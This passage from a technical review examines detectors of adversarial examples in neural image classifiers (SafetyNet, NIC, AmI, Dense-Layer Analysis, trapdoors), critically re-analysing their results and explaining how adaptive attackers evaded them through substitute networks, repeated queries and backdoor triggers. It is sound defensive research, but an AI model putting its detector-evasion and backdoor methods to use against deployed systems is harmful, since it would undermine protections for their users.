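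The SceneProof results also bear on whether activation-based detectors recognise attacks or merely unusual images. The detector on VGG19's last hidden layer flagged 11.6% of natural real pairs, but 79.2% of pairs that had only been heavily JPEG-compressed, not optimised to fool the network. Lu and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted SceneProof to reject unfamiliar data. These false positives would be a serious problem for a system that must accept poor-quality images from ordinary users.

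### Bar functions and p-domains

To explain why adversarial examples should have odd patterns, Lu and colleagues proposed that the input space contains regions they call p-domains. A p-domain is a union of linear regions with three properties: it contains few or no examples, natural images are very unlikely to fall in it, and some neuron has a large output inside it and a small output outside.

They first showed that a ReLU network can represent such a region. Writing R for the ReLU function, they defined a basic bar function on one input value xᵢ:

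φ(x) = [R(xᵢ − s + ε) − 2R(xᵢ − s) + R(xᵢ − s − ε)] / ε

This function is a narrow triangular spike that reaches 1 at xᵢ = s and is zero wherever xᵢ is more than ε from s. With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, it equals 1 at 0.5, falls to 0.5 at 0.55 and is 0 at 0.7, where the terms 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1 cancel. A second ReLU can combine spikes on several inputs. For two inputs, R(φ₁ + φ₂ − 1) is positive only where the two spikes add up to more than 1, which is a small patch around one point. Later layers can multiply this output by a large factor and feed it into the classifier's decision.

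If natural images never fall in that patch, the training loss does not constrain the network's output there. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages extreme values but does not force them to zero. Lu and colleagues suspect that training steps that overshoot leave large values in these empty patches. The network would still do well on ordinary test images, because those don't fall in the patch either. An attacker could move an image a short distance into the patch and exploit the large output. Because linear regions are small, the move would cross many of their boundaries and switch many ReLUs, producing the unusual pattern that SafetyNet is designed to detect.

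The theory explains how networks can generalise well and still be easy to attack, but the construction shows only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show that ordinary training finds such weights, or that attacks exploit the resulting regions. Lu and colleagues point out that large networks can fit randomly labelled images and that ReLU layers can greatly amplify their inputs. Both facts make p-domains plausible, but neither shows that a trained network contains one.

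Lu and colleagues expect the number of linear regions to grow exponentially with the input's dimension, so that the vast majority contain no examples. A natural test image will then usually fall in an empty region too, so emptiness alone would not distinguish adversarial examples. For the theory to hold, adversarial examples must land in regions with unusually large activations, or cross more boundaries than a random change of the same size would. An experimenter could measure both.

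The DeepFool results count against the strong form of the hypothesis. Without the confidence rule, 45.26% of the DeepFool images on ImageNet were mislabelled and had codes that SafetyNet accepted. Evidently, at least some adversarial examples get their wrong label from a pattern that the detector accepts as normal. They may lie just across a decision boundary, as in the small network at the start, where a slight shift changed the class without switching any unit.

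Lu and colleagues also used bar functions to argue that evasion is computationally intractable, but this conclusion is too strong. Suppose an attacker wants one bit of the code to take a prescribed value, and the neuron behind it adds up two spikes, one at 0 and one at 1, with ε below 0.5. The inputs that turn the bit on then form two separate pieces, so the search space is not convex. Lu and colleagues infer intractability from this, but a non-convex problem that is hard in the worst case may still be solvable with approximate methods. Attackers routinely solve such a non-convex problem when they fool an unprotected neural network. The attacker also needs only one point in one of the pieces, and can use any code that the SVM accepts.

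### An evaluation with limited access

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) reported in *Stochastic Substitute Training* that they had evaded a version of SafetyNet almost every time. In their gray-box threat model, the attacker could submit images and see the detector's score and the classifier's logits, the numbers the classifier converts into class probabilities. The attacker did not know the weights of the detector or the classifier, or which layer the detector read.

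The SafetyNet code was not public, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the system for MNIST. Their classifier was 99.15% accurate. They quantised its 2,048-unit hidden layer into four levels and trained an RBF-SVM on the codes, using Carlini-Wagner examples made from 5,000 training images. The SVM was 95.15% accurate. They kept SafetyNet's confidence rule and its limit of 0.25.

Hashemi and colleagues attacked SafetyNet using substitute networks trained to imitate the outputs of the classifier and the detector. Unlike SafetyNet, the substitutes had ordinary gradients. They tested the attack on the first 100 test digits that the classifier labelled correctly and the detector accepted. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the label, satisfied the confidence rule and passed the SVM. It succeeded on 98% of the digits, with a mean L2 change of 3.37.

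With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L2 change of 3.37 is equivalent to shifting each of the 784 pixels by about 0.12. On a separate MNIST classifier with no defence, the same approach needed a mean change of 1.57, and a white-box Carlini-Wagner attack needed 1.25. SafetyNet seems to have roughly doubled the change an attacker had to make, although the comparison is approximate because the classifiers differed.

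Weaker attackers did much worse against the same system. One who could see only the predicted labels never succeeded at any of the four perturbation sizes tested. Another, who prepared images on four separately trained networks and never queried the target, had a success rate of at most 17%, with mean L2 changes of 5.58 or more. A defender who ran only these two tests would have concluded that SafetyNet was close to secure. SafetyNet does offer some protection against attackers who see only the final answer, but this depends on keeping the logits and the detector's score secret.

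The evaluation covered only 100 small digits, and Hashemi and colleagues had to choose the quantisation thresholds themselves because Lu and colleagues had not explained how to set them. The result therefore doesn't give a success rate for the original ImageNet detector. But the rebuilt system had the same quantisation, kernel and confidence rule, so the result still undermines the argument that discrete codes make evasion intractable. A white-box attacker can compute every output that the gray-box attacker used, so full access could only have made the attack easier.

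*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), published after this reply, repeats the original claim that SafetyNet is relatively robust to joint attacks because it forces the adversary to solve a difficult optimisation problem.

### Why hiding gradients leaves adversarial examples in place

An adversarial example exists if some input close to the original gets the wrong label and passes the detector. Gradients are one way to search for it. The small network from the first section classifies the input (0.6, 0.5) as A and the input (0.57, 0.54), which is 0.05 away, as B. If the network output only its label, as 0 for A and 1 for B, the gradient of this output would be zero at both points. An attack that followed the gradient would never move from the first input, even though the second would still be classified as B.

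Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this observation into a general criticism of how researchers test defences. They use "gradient masking" for any defence whose gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples, and "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the masking follows from the design. They distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative.
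- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become unusably large or small, usually after a very long chain of computation.

SafetyNet's quantisation is a clear case of gradient shattering. Its narrow kernel also makes gradients vanish, because of distance from the support vectors rather than the length of the computation.

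Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that the designers had set for attackers. SafetyNet was not among the nine, but thermometer encoding, one of the defeated defences, also used quantisation, applied to input pixels instead of hidden units. Without training on adversarial examples, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% under an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

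The nine also included local intrinsic dimensionality, a method that uses the distances between an image's activations and those of its nearest neighbours at each layer. Finding the nearest neighbours is another step that gradients cannot pass through. Athalye and colleagues did not need to deal with that step, because the detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples made without knowledge of it. Lu and colleagues had found high-confidence examples easier to catch, so the trade-off behind their confidence rule may not hold for other detectors.

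Lu and colleagues note that concealing gradients "does not work as a defense for current networks", and that attackers can use the gradient of a similar network instead. They believed SafetyNet was an exception because their own attacks on it had failed. Athalye and colleagues explain that this kind of evidence is weak because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

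Some test results can reveal masked gradients without a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list several, including a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, an attack that stays below 100% success even when the change to the input can be any size, and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. SafetyNet showed the last sign on SceneProof, where the transfer attack on real scenes reached 27.2% and the white-box attack reached 3.7%. The white-box attack did better than the transfer attack when the classifier had no detector, so SafetyNet probably caused the reversal.

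Comparing accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks can also show which part of a quantised network causes the masking. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers that had two-bit activations and were trained on adversarial examples. A version that used the tanh function kept 71.03% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 61.57% under a black-box one, even though the black-box attacker had less information. With ReLU6, a ReLU whose output is capped at 6, the white-box attack did more damage, as expected, leaving 48.90% accuracy compared with 59.44% under the black-box attack. Both versions had the same number of activation levels, which suggests that tanh was the main cause of the masking and means that quantised activations do not always mask gradients.

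*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes several metrics for it, since most existing tests give only a yes or no answer. Gradient masking has become more important in practice as developers compress models to run on phones and other small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy quantisation makes these models look resistant to simple gradient attacks, and that adversarial examples made on a full-precision copy often work better on the compressed model than on an uncompressed one.

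## NIC and the checking of invariants between layers

SafetyNet reads a single late layer and must be trained on adversarial examples. In *NIC*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a detector that trains only on ordinary inputs and reads every layer, as well as the step from each layer to the next. The name stands for neural-network invariant checking. In software, an invariant is a condition that holds whenever a program runs correctly, so a violation is a sign that something has gone wrong.

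The idea comes from defences for ordinary programs. An attacker who exploits a bug may redirect the program to an instruction it shouldn't reach, or corrupt its data while it follows the usual path. Control-flow checks catch a redirected program by allowing an instruction to run only after one of a fixed set of predecessors. Assertions catch corrupted data by testing whether the values make sense. In Ma and colleagues' example, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers checks that one of two permitted lines called it and that its input isn't negative.

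A ReLU network has similar weak points, because each ReLU acts as a branch that is either on or off. An attack can change which branches the network takes, or it can keep the same branches and change the values passing through them. Ma and colleagues call the first route the provenance channel and the second the value channel. A layer's provenance is the relation between the neurons that are on in the previous layer and those that are on in the layer itself.

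Ma and colleagues illustrated both channels in the slides for their conference talk, using a digit classifier with two layers of four neurons:

| Input | Layer 1 activations | Layer 2 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Ordinary 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Attack through values | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |
| Attack through provenance | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

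The attack through values spreads activity evenly over all neurons, which neither digit does, so a check on either layer would catch it. The attack through provenance produces activity like that of a 1 in the first layer and a 0 in the second. Each layer looks normal on its own, so only a check that compares them can detect the attack.

### Learning the invariants

A programmer can write down exactly which lines may call a function, but nobody can write down which activations are proper for a picture of a dog. NIC therefore learns its invariants as probability distributions. Building and using the detector takes five steps:

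1. The defender runs clean training inputs through the network and records the activations of every layer.
2. For each layer, the defender fits a model of what its activations normally look like. This is the layer's value invariant.
3. For each layer, the defender freezes the network up to that point and attaches a new softmax layer, which turns activations into class probabilities. Only the new layer is trained, and it predicts the same classes as the full network.
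4. For each pair of consecutive layers, the defender joins the two lists of class probabilities and fits a model of which combinations are normal. This is the pair's provenance invariant.
5. For a new input, every invariant gives a score for how normal the input is, and a final model combines all the scores into one decision.

If aₗ(x) is the vector of activations at layer l, the classifier attached there computes

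Dₗ(x) = softmax(Wₗ aₗ(x) + cₗ)

where Wₗ and cₗ are the newly trained weights and constants. The provenance invariant for layers l and l + 1 then takes Dₗ(x) and Dₗ₊₁(x) as its input.

Ma and colleagues model a pair of layers using the outputs of the classifiers attached to them. For an ImageNet network, this takes only 2,000 numbers, one for each class at each layer. They would have preferred to model the activations of both layers directly, but a single layer in one of their networks has 802,816 neurons, and the joint distribution of two such layers would be too sparse to learn.

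They explain what is left after this reduction with a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer picks up simple features. Its attached classifier associates beak, feather and claws with birds, wing, tooth and fur with bats, and tooth, fur, claws and tail with dogs. The next layer has more abstract features, such as "four legs", which points to a dog, and "two wings", which fits both a bird and a bat. Ma and colleagues give the combinations marked with an asterisk, and the others follow from the same features:

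| Earlier layer predicts | Next layer: bird | Next layer: bat | Next layer: dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | likely | plausible | unlikely |
| Bat | likely* | likely* | unlikely |
| Dog | unlikely* | unlikely | likely* |

A change from bat to bird is harmless, because both animals have wings and the change may just be a correction. But if the answer changes from dog to bird, this suggests that something other than the animal's features caused the final answer.

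Ma and colleagues found much the same pattern in a real face recognition network with 2,622 identities and a backdoor that makes it label anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a triggered photograph of another actor, Mark Pellegrino, the classifier attached to layer 17 gave Pellegrino a probability of 87%, but the one attached to layer 18 gave Buckley 93%. For typical clean photographs, confidence in the right person barely changes between these layers.

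Ma and colleagues define provenance by which neurons are on, but they fit the provenance invariant to class probabilities rather than to the activation pattern itself. Many different patterns can produce the same probabilities, so an attack that produced a strange pattern but moved the probabilities gradually from one class to another could pass this check. A value invariant might still detect it.

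### Learning from one class

All the models that score or combine the invariants are one-class support vector machines. Such a model is trained on only one kind of example and learns a boundary around it. Anything outside the boundary counts as abnormal, so NIC needs no samples of attacks. SafetyNet's support vector machine, by contrast, was trained on both natural and adversarial codes. Ma and colleagues also changed the usual yes-or-no output into a probability of belonging to the class.

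The shape of the boundary greatly affects detection. On an MNIST network, the radial basis function kernel, which SafetyNet also uses, detected 100% of the images from every attack. A polynomial kernel detected between 79% and 99%. A linear kernel detected fewer than half for all but one attack, as might be expected if ordinary activations lie in many small clusters that no single flat boundary can enclose. Ma and colleagues do not give false positive rates for this comparison, so part of the difference could come from some kernels flagging more inputs overall, including clean ones.

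The detector adds fairly little to the running time because it reuses activations that the network computes anyway. The increase was less than 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and less than 30% on ImageNet.

### Eleven attacks and thirteen networks

Ma and colleagues tested NIC against 11 attacks on 13 networks, but did not test any network against all 11. They made 100 attacked inputs for each pair of attack and network they tested. Seven of the attacks use the network's gradients: FGSM, an iterative version of it, DeepFool, the three Carlini-Wagner attacks, and JSMA, which alters the most influential pixels one after another. The other four change the content of an image. One darkens or brightens the whole image, one covers part of it with a rectangle, one adds specks of dirt, and one uses a trojan trigger.

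| Data and attacks | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient attacks | 2.5–3.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient attacks | 3.8–4.2% | 91–100% |
| ImageNet, gradient attacks | 7.2–14.6% | 89–100% |
| MNIST, lighting, rectangle and dirt | 2.5–3.4% | 100% |
| ImageNet, lighting, rectangle and dirt | 13.8–15.9% | 100% |
| MNIST and faces, trojan triggers | 2.4–3.7% | 100% |

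DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect, as it had been for SafetyNet, and probably for the same reason.

A detection rate of 100% here means 100 images out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 97%. False positives are a bigger obstacle to using NIC on photographs. On ResNet-50, NIC flagged about one in seven ordinary ImageNet images, roughly the same rate as the much simpler bit vote on the same type of network.

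The trojan results cover three networks and one way of building a backdoor. The attacker finds a trigger that excites chosen neurons in a trained network, then retrains a limited part of the network. Ma and colleagues found that triggered images had normal activations before the altered layer and that the predictions changed abruptly there. NIC is well suited to detecting such a sudden change. The experiments did not include a backdoor learned throughout the network's training, which might spread the change over many layers.

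Ma and colleagues also compared NIC with four other detectors and found it the most consistent. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs for an image and for simplified copies of it, caught 43% of FGSM images on ImageNet, while NIC caught all of them. The comparison used the Inceptionv3 network and lists a false positive rate of 7.2% for NIC, but the main results list 13.8% for Inceptionv3 and 7.2% for MobileNets. In the comparison, feature squeezing had a false positive rate of 8.3%, and HGD, a detector that removes noise from images, had 9.7%. If 13.8% is the correct figure for NIC, it caught more attacks partly by accepting more false alarms.

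### Which invariant catches which attack

To see what each kind of invariant contributes, Ma and colleagues ran the detector with only one kind at a time. These are some of the detection rates:

| Attack | Provenance only | Value only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM, ImageNet | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | 69% | 78% | 91% |
| DeepFool, ImageNet | 81% | 53% | 90% |
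| Carlini-Wagner L0, ImageNet | 100% | 12–29% | 100% |
| Trojan trigger, faces | 100% | 46% | 100% |

Value invariants catch attacks that change every pixel slightly, and provenance invariants catch those that change a few pixels a lot. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons whose activations vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of an ordinary input from the average is then about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. An attack that shifts every neuron by 0.3 adds 900 to this distance, more than six times the normal variation. An attack that shifts ten neurons by 3 each adds only 90, which is within the normal variation. But those ten neurons may still determine what the next layers do, in which case the predictions at the following layer no longer fit the predictions at this one.

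The DeepFool results show the benefit of using both kinds of invariant. On CIFAR-10, provenance invariants missed 31% of DeepFool images and value invariants missed 22%. If these misses were independent and NIC flagged every image that either kind flagged, it would miss about 7%, and it actually missed 9%. For ImageNet, the same calculation predicts 9% and NIC missed 10%, so the two kinds of check make largely independent mistakes.

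The two kinds of invariants also raise false alarms on different images. On ImageNet, the provenance invariants alone flagged 5.8% of ordinary images, the value invariants alone flagged 1.4%, and the full detector flagged 7.2%, the sum of the two. The other networks in the comparison show the same pattern. Each new kind of check therefore adds its own false alarms to the total.

### An attacker who knows about NIC

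Ma and colleagues also tested NIC against an attacker who knew the network, the data and every detail of the trained detector. To make the attack harder, they trained several detectors on randomly scaled and rounded activations, and NIC chose among them at random at run time. The test used the majority vote of three detectors. Rounding and random choice both produce obfuscated gradients, which Athalye and colleagues had criticised the year before.

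The attack was a version of Carlini-Wagner L2 that targeted the network and the detector together. A constant in the attack balances keeping the change small against getting the wrong answer accepted. When this constant was limited to between 0.001 and 1,000,000, the attack failed on every image. Without the limit, it succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues describe the failure as evidence that NIC is robust to attacks of normal confidence. But a real attacker can choose any value for the constant, so NIC's robustness should be judged by the 97% success rate.

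They conclude from the test that NIC forces an attacker to make changes 1.4 times as large and spend 1,200 times as long on MNIST. The two numbers have different baselines. The factor of 1.4 compares the mean L2 change of 3.98 with 2.80 for feature squeezing, another detector. The factor of 1,200 is relative to a network without a detector, where an image took about 1 second to make. It took 420 seconds with one detector and 1,200 with three. The change of 3.98 is also a little larger than the 3.37 that Hashemi and colleagues needed to evade SafetyNet, although the networks and attacks differed.

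These figures are for one attack, and a better one might need less time or a smaller change to the image. There is some reason to expect this, because the attack was designed to keep the hidden activations close to those of the original image, whereas NIC only checks whether they resemble those of ordinary inputs.

The extra time also matters more to some attackers than to others. At 20 minutes an image on a desktop computer, a million images would take 38 years, but someone who wants to unlock one phone with one photograph would hardly notice the delay. More computers would shorten the wait in either case.

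Having to change the image more is a more lasting obstacle for the attacker, at least where people can see the input. Many of the images that evaded NIC were unrecognisable to a human, and by the usual definition an image altered that much is no longer an adversarial example. Ma and colleagues do not report what share of the successful images stayed recognisable. If nobody looks at the inputs, as when a phone unlocks automatically, the attacker may not care whether the image is recognisable.

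In their slides, Ma and colleagues describe NIC as "still vulnerable to such adaptive attacks". They did not test an adaptive backdoor, where the attacker would train the network so that consecutive layers agree on triggered images. Their perfect detection result for trojan triggers therefore applies only to attackers who did not try to hide the triggers from NIC.

### AmI and its re-examination

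NIC's own designers reported all these figures. Shortly before, four of them had presented a related detector, AmI, which other researchers have re-examined in some detail. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI for face recognition. Like NIC, it learns only from ordinary images. It is based on the assumption that correct identification of a face depends on features people recognise, such as eyes, nose and mouth, while an adversarial example gets its wrong label from other, uninterpretable neurons.

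To find the neurons for noses, for example, Tao and colleagues replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed more than the layer's median. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed no more than the median. They called the neurons on both lists "witnesses" for the nose. Each layer had fewer than 20 witnesses per feature. AmI runs a second copy of the network with the witnesses strengthened and many of the other neurons weakened, and flags a photograph if the two copies name different people.

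A witness with activation v gets the new value

v′ = εv + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / βσ)) v

where min is the smallest and σ the standard deviation of the witness activations in the layer. Tao and colleagues set ε to 1.15 and β to 60. An activation three standard deviations above the minimum is then multiplied by 1.20. With β at 5, the factor would be 1.60, so a smaller β changes the second copy much more. They reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples on average across seven attacks, with a false positive rate of 9.91%.

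The abstract of Carlini (2019), *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, is the single word "No." Carlini generated adversarial examples for the original network without taking AmI into account, and repeated this until AmI accepted one. He succeeded every time within an L-infinity limit of 0.01, so the detection rate was 0%, lower than the rate at which AmI flagged ordinary faces. He also pointed out that Tao and colleagues had not stated a threat model, so it was unclear which attacks AmI was supposed to withstand.

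AmI's reported detection rates of 94% and 0% may describe the same behaviour, because Tao and colleagues counted single images, while Carlini counted attackers who could keep trying until one image passed. Carlini needed a median of 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was just under 3%, and AmI rejected about 97% of the individual images. His attacker ignored AmI when making the images but had to find out whether AmI rejected each one, either from a copy of the detector or from repeated attempts on the real system. Repeated attempts could also work against NIC, which missed about one DeepFool image in ten on most of the ImageNet networks. An attacker with a 10% chance each time would need ten attempts on average.

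Qian Ma (who did not work on AmI or NIC), Ye and Mehnaz tried to reproduce both results in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023). With β at its published value of 60, AmI detected only 19% and 40% of images in two versions of an attack that adds a patch, where Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. They matched the published rates exactly, but only by using a different β for each attack, ranging from 8 to 19, which a defender could not do without knowing which attack was coming.

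They also found that with β set to 5, AmI caught the Carlini-Wagner images it had missed at 60, and they criticised Carlini for counting only AmI's misses. Two of them, Ma and Ye, later published the full counts in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), for which they generated 6,705 attacked images with Carlini's code and sorted them by outcome.

| Outcome | β = 60 | β = 5 |
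|---|---|---|
| Network right, image accepted | 4,241 | 437 |
| Network right, image flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Network fooled, image flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Network fooled, image accepted | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At a β of 5, AmI caught all 1,320 images that fooled the network. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 failed attacks, which the network had labelled correctly. These weren't untouched photographs, so 92% isn't quite the false positive rate on ordinary inputs. Still, AmI flagged nearly everything at that setting, so it is hard to call this detection.

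The counts in the column for the default setting don't show how often AmI misses an attack at β = 60. Changing β affects only the second copy of the network, so the same images should fool the original network in both columns. But the default column leaves out 2,441 images, and by subtraction these must include 1,307 of the 1,320 that fooled the network. Ma and Ye also got different results on different operating systems and deep learning frameworks, and they recommend that evaluations report false positives as well as misses.

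### Invariants that a solver can prove

NIC's invariants describe what usually happens, whereas Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for patterns of on and off neurons that guarantee a particular output for every possible input that produces them. *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) cites this work as "Finding invariants in deep neural networks" and refers to its "layer invariants".

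Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers:

N₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), N₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
N₃ = ReLU(0.5N₁ − 0.2N₂), N₄ = ReLU(−0.5N₁ + 0.1N₂)
y₁ = N₃ − N₄, y₂ = N₄ − N₃

The network assigns an input to class 1 if y₁ is larger than y₂. If N₁ is on and N₂ is off, N₃ equals 0.5N₁, which is positive, and N₄ is zero, so y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative. Every input with this pattern is therefore assigned to class 1, including untested inputs. If N₁ and N₂ are both on, the pattern doesn't determine the class. For example, the input (1, 0) gets class 1 and the input (4, 3) gets class 2.

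A useful pattern constrains as few neurons as possible, because each extra condition excludes some inputs. Gopinath and colleagues found patterns in two ways. In the first, they started with the complete activation pattern of one input and dropped neurons for as long as a solver called Reluplex could still prove the result. In the second, they recorded the patterns of many inputs, trained a decision tree to predict the output from the on/off states of one layer, and had the solver check the tree's rules. A pattern that fixes a neuron and all the neurons that feed into it covers a convex region of the input space, while a pattern within a single hidden layer covers a union of such regions, so it usually includes many more inputs.

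They applied this to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The network they analysed has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. A pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of the 384,221 available inputs and implied the advice "clear of conflict". The solver proved a refined version in under five minutes. Such patterns can also shorten other proofs. One safety property took 31 minutes to prove directly, but only 7 minutes in two steps, from the inputs to the pattern and from the pattern to the advice. The faster proof required a much stricter pattern, which fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

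A proof of this kind is of limited help against attacks. No input can violate a proved implication, so a detector cannot find attacks by looking for violations. A defender could instead accept only inputs that lie in a proved region, but the proof guarantees what the network will output there, not that the output is correct. If an attacker moves an image of a dog into a region where the network always outputs "bird", the image passes this check and is still misclassified.

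Proofs are also hard to obtain for large networks. Even for a network with 300 hidden ReLUs, some queries did not finish within 12 hours, while some layers of the ImageNet networks in NIC's tests have hundreds of thousands of units. For such cases, Gopinath and colleagues suggest accepting a pattern if it predicts the output with high probability on held-out data. The pattern is then a statistical regularity like NIC's, and an attacker's inputs need not resemble the data that supported it.

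## Dense-layer analysis and trapdoor signatures

NIC learns what ordinary activations look like and flags everything else. A defender can instead look for a signature of the attacks themselves. One approach trains a second network on the activations of attacked inputs. Another plants a weakness in the model so that attacks converge on it and produce similar activations. Both approaches did well in their designers' tests, but attackers who knew about the detectors later defeated both.

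### A detector attached to the classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector subnetwork to one layer of an image classifier. The subnetwork outputs an estimated probability that the image is adversarial. Lu and colleagues later compared it with SafetyNet.

Metzen and colleagues first trained the classifier as usual. They then made an adversarial version of every training image, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the detector to tell the adversarial images from the originals. Freezing the weights kept the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images unchanged, at 91.3% on CIFAR-10.

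Goodfellow and colleagues offer one explanation of how a network can detect changes too small for people to see. A neuron adds up its inputs, so many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 values. Suppose a neuron gives each of them a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attack moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum. The neuron's z then rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.31. Tanay and Griffin objected that the ordinary sum also grows with the number of inputs. The calculation therefore shows how an invisible change can reach the activations, but it doesn't show that the change will be large compared with the activations' ordinary values.

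Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one attack also recognised similar and weaker ones. But the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a similar detector, trained on FGSM images with one perturbation size, could not detect images with a different size, especially a smaller one.

### Dense-Layer Analysis

In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on the activations of a classifier's dense layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They hypothesised that adversarial examples cause a distinctive pattern of activity in these layers, regardless of the attack used.

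Sperl and colleagues' method, Dense-Layer Analysis, starts with a trained classifier and its training data. The defender attacks the classifier, keeps the images that fool it, and records the dense-layer activations for both these and the ordinary images. A second network, called the alarm model, takes the activations of all the dense layers, joined into one list, as input. The alarm model has five hidden layers of 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 ReLU neurons, and two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". Sperl and colleagues trained a separate alarm model for each attack and a combined one on all of them. If the alarm model flags an input in use, a human expert examines it.

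These are some of the results for alarm models tested on the attack they were trained on:

| Data and classifier | Attack | F1 score | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | FGSM | 0.988 | 100% | 2% |
| MNIST, LeNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.977 | 98% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | FGSM | 0.847 | 87% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | Carlini-Wagner | 0.733 | 72% | 24% |
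| CIFAR-10, ResNet | DeepFool | 0.833 | 89% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.727 | 78% | 37% |

The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. If half of the test images are attacked, t is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, it equals

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

A perfect detector scores 1 and one that flags every image scores 0.667, so the score of 0.727 for Carlini-Wagner images on ResNet is only slightly above that baseline. The MNIST results are much stronger, but handwritten digits are an easy test.

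The combined alarm model looks better than it is for the same reason. On the small CIFAR-10 network, it scored 0.932 on a test set containing all the attacks, which Sperl and colleagues describe as superior performance. They do not give its false positive rate, but it can be calculated from their other results. If A is the accuracy on a balanced test set, the detection rate is

t = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

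and the false positive rate is t + 1 − 2A. For FGSM images, the combined model had an accuracy of 0.708 and an F1 score of 0.771. It therefore caught about 98% of the attacked images and also flagged about 57% of the ordinary ones. The results for the other attacks give nearly the same false positive rate. The score rose to 0.932 on the combined test set because attacked images outnumbered ordinary ones by roughly five to one. With that mix, flagging everything scores 0.91.

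### Attacks that the alarm model had not seen

Sperl and colleagues also tested each alarm model on attacks it had not been trained on. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the models trained on FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and another iterative version of FGSM detected the other three attacks almost as well as the attack they were trained on, with F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.86. DeepFool had been the hardest attack for SafetyNet and NIC, but here it was no harder to detect than FGSM.

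The same four models had F1 scores of only 0.41 to 0.47 on images from the Carlini-Wagner attack. By the calculation above, they detected 30% to 36% of these images, with false positive rates of 16% to 19%. The results on ResNet were similar. An alarm model trained on Carlini-Wagner images also did worse on the other attacks than the models trained on those attacks did.

Sperl and colleagues concluded that their method will most likely detect future, unknown attacks. The results support this only for new attacks that resemble the old ones. Carlini-Wagner was the strongest attack in the experiment, and a defender who had not trained on it would have missed most of its images.

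The method also detected attacks on networks that process text and sound, although each experiment used only one kind of attack. For a classifier of film reviews, the researchers replaced words with similar ones until the prediction changed, and the alarm model detected the altered reviews with an F1 score of 0.960. For a speech recognition system, they used an alarm model that could handle recordings of different lengths, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.820.

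Two further checks help show what the alarm models respond to. In the first, Sperl and colleagues included ordinary images with random noise equal in size to the distortion in the attacked images. The F1 score for FGSM on LeNet fell from 0.988 to 0.896, and the other scores they report fell by less. The alarm models were therefore not simply detecting noise, a possibility that had not been ruled out for the vote on ResNet-50's bits.

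In the second experiment, Sperl and colleagues tried and failed to train an alarm model to recognise ordinary images that the classifier had mislabelled without any attack. They took this as support for their hypothesis that adversarial examples have a distinctive pattern. It also means that the pattern does not come from the wrong label, so it probably comes from the way the attack changes the image. An attack that changed the image differently might not produce the pattern.

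### Planting a trapdoor

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted a known backdoor, which they call a trapdoor, in the model they wanted to protect, rather than relying on attacks to leave a natural trace. The trapdoor acts as a honeypot, a deliberate weakness that attracts attackers so that the defender can recognise them.

To protect every label, the defender gives each one its own trapdoor, a pattern of five small squares with random colours in random places. Inside the squares, the defender blends the pattern faintly into the image:

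new value = 0.9 × original value + 0.1 × pattern value

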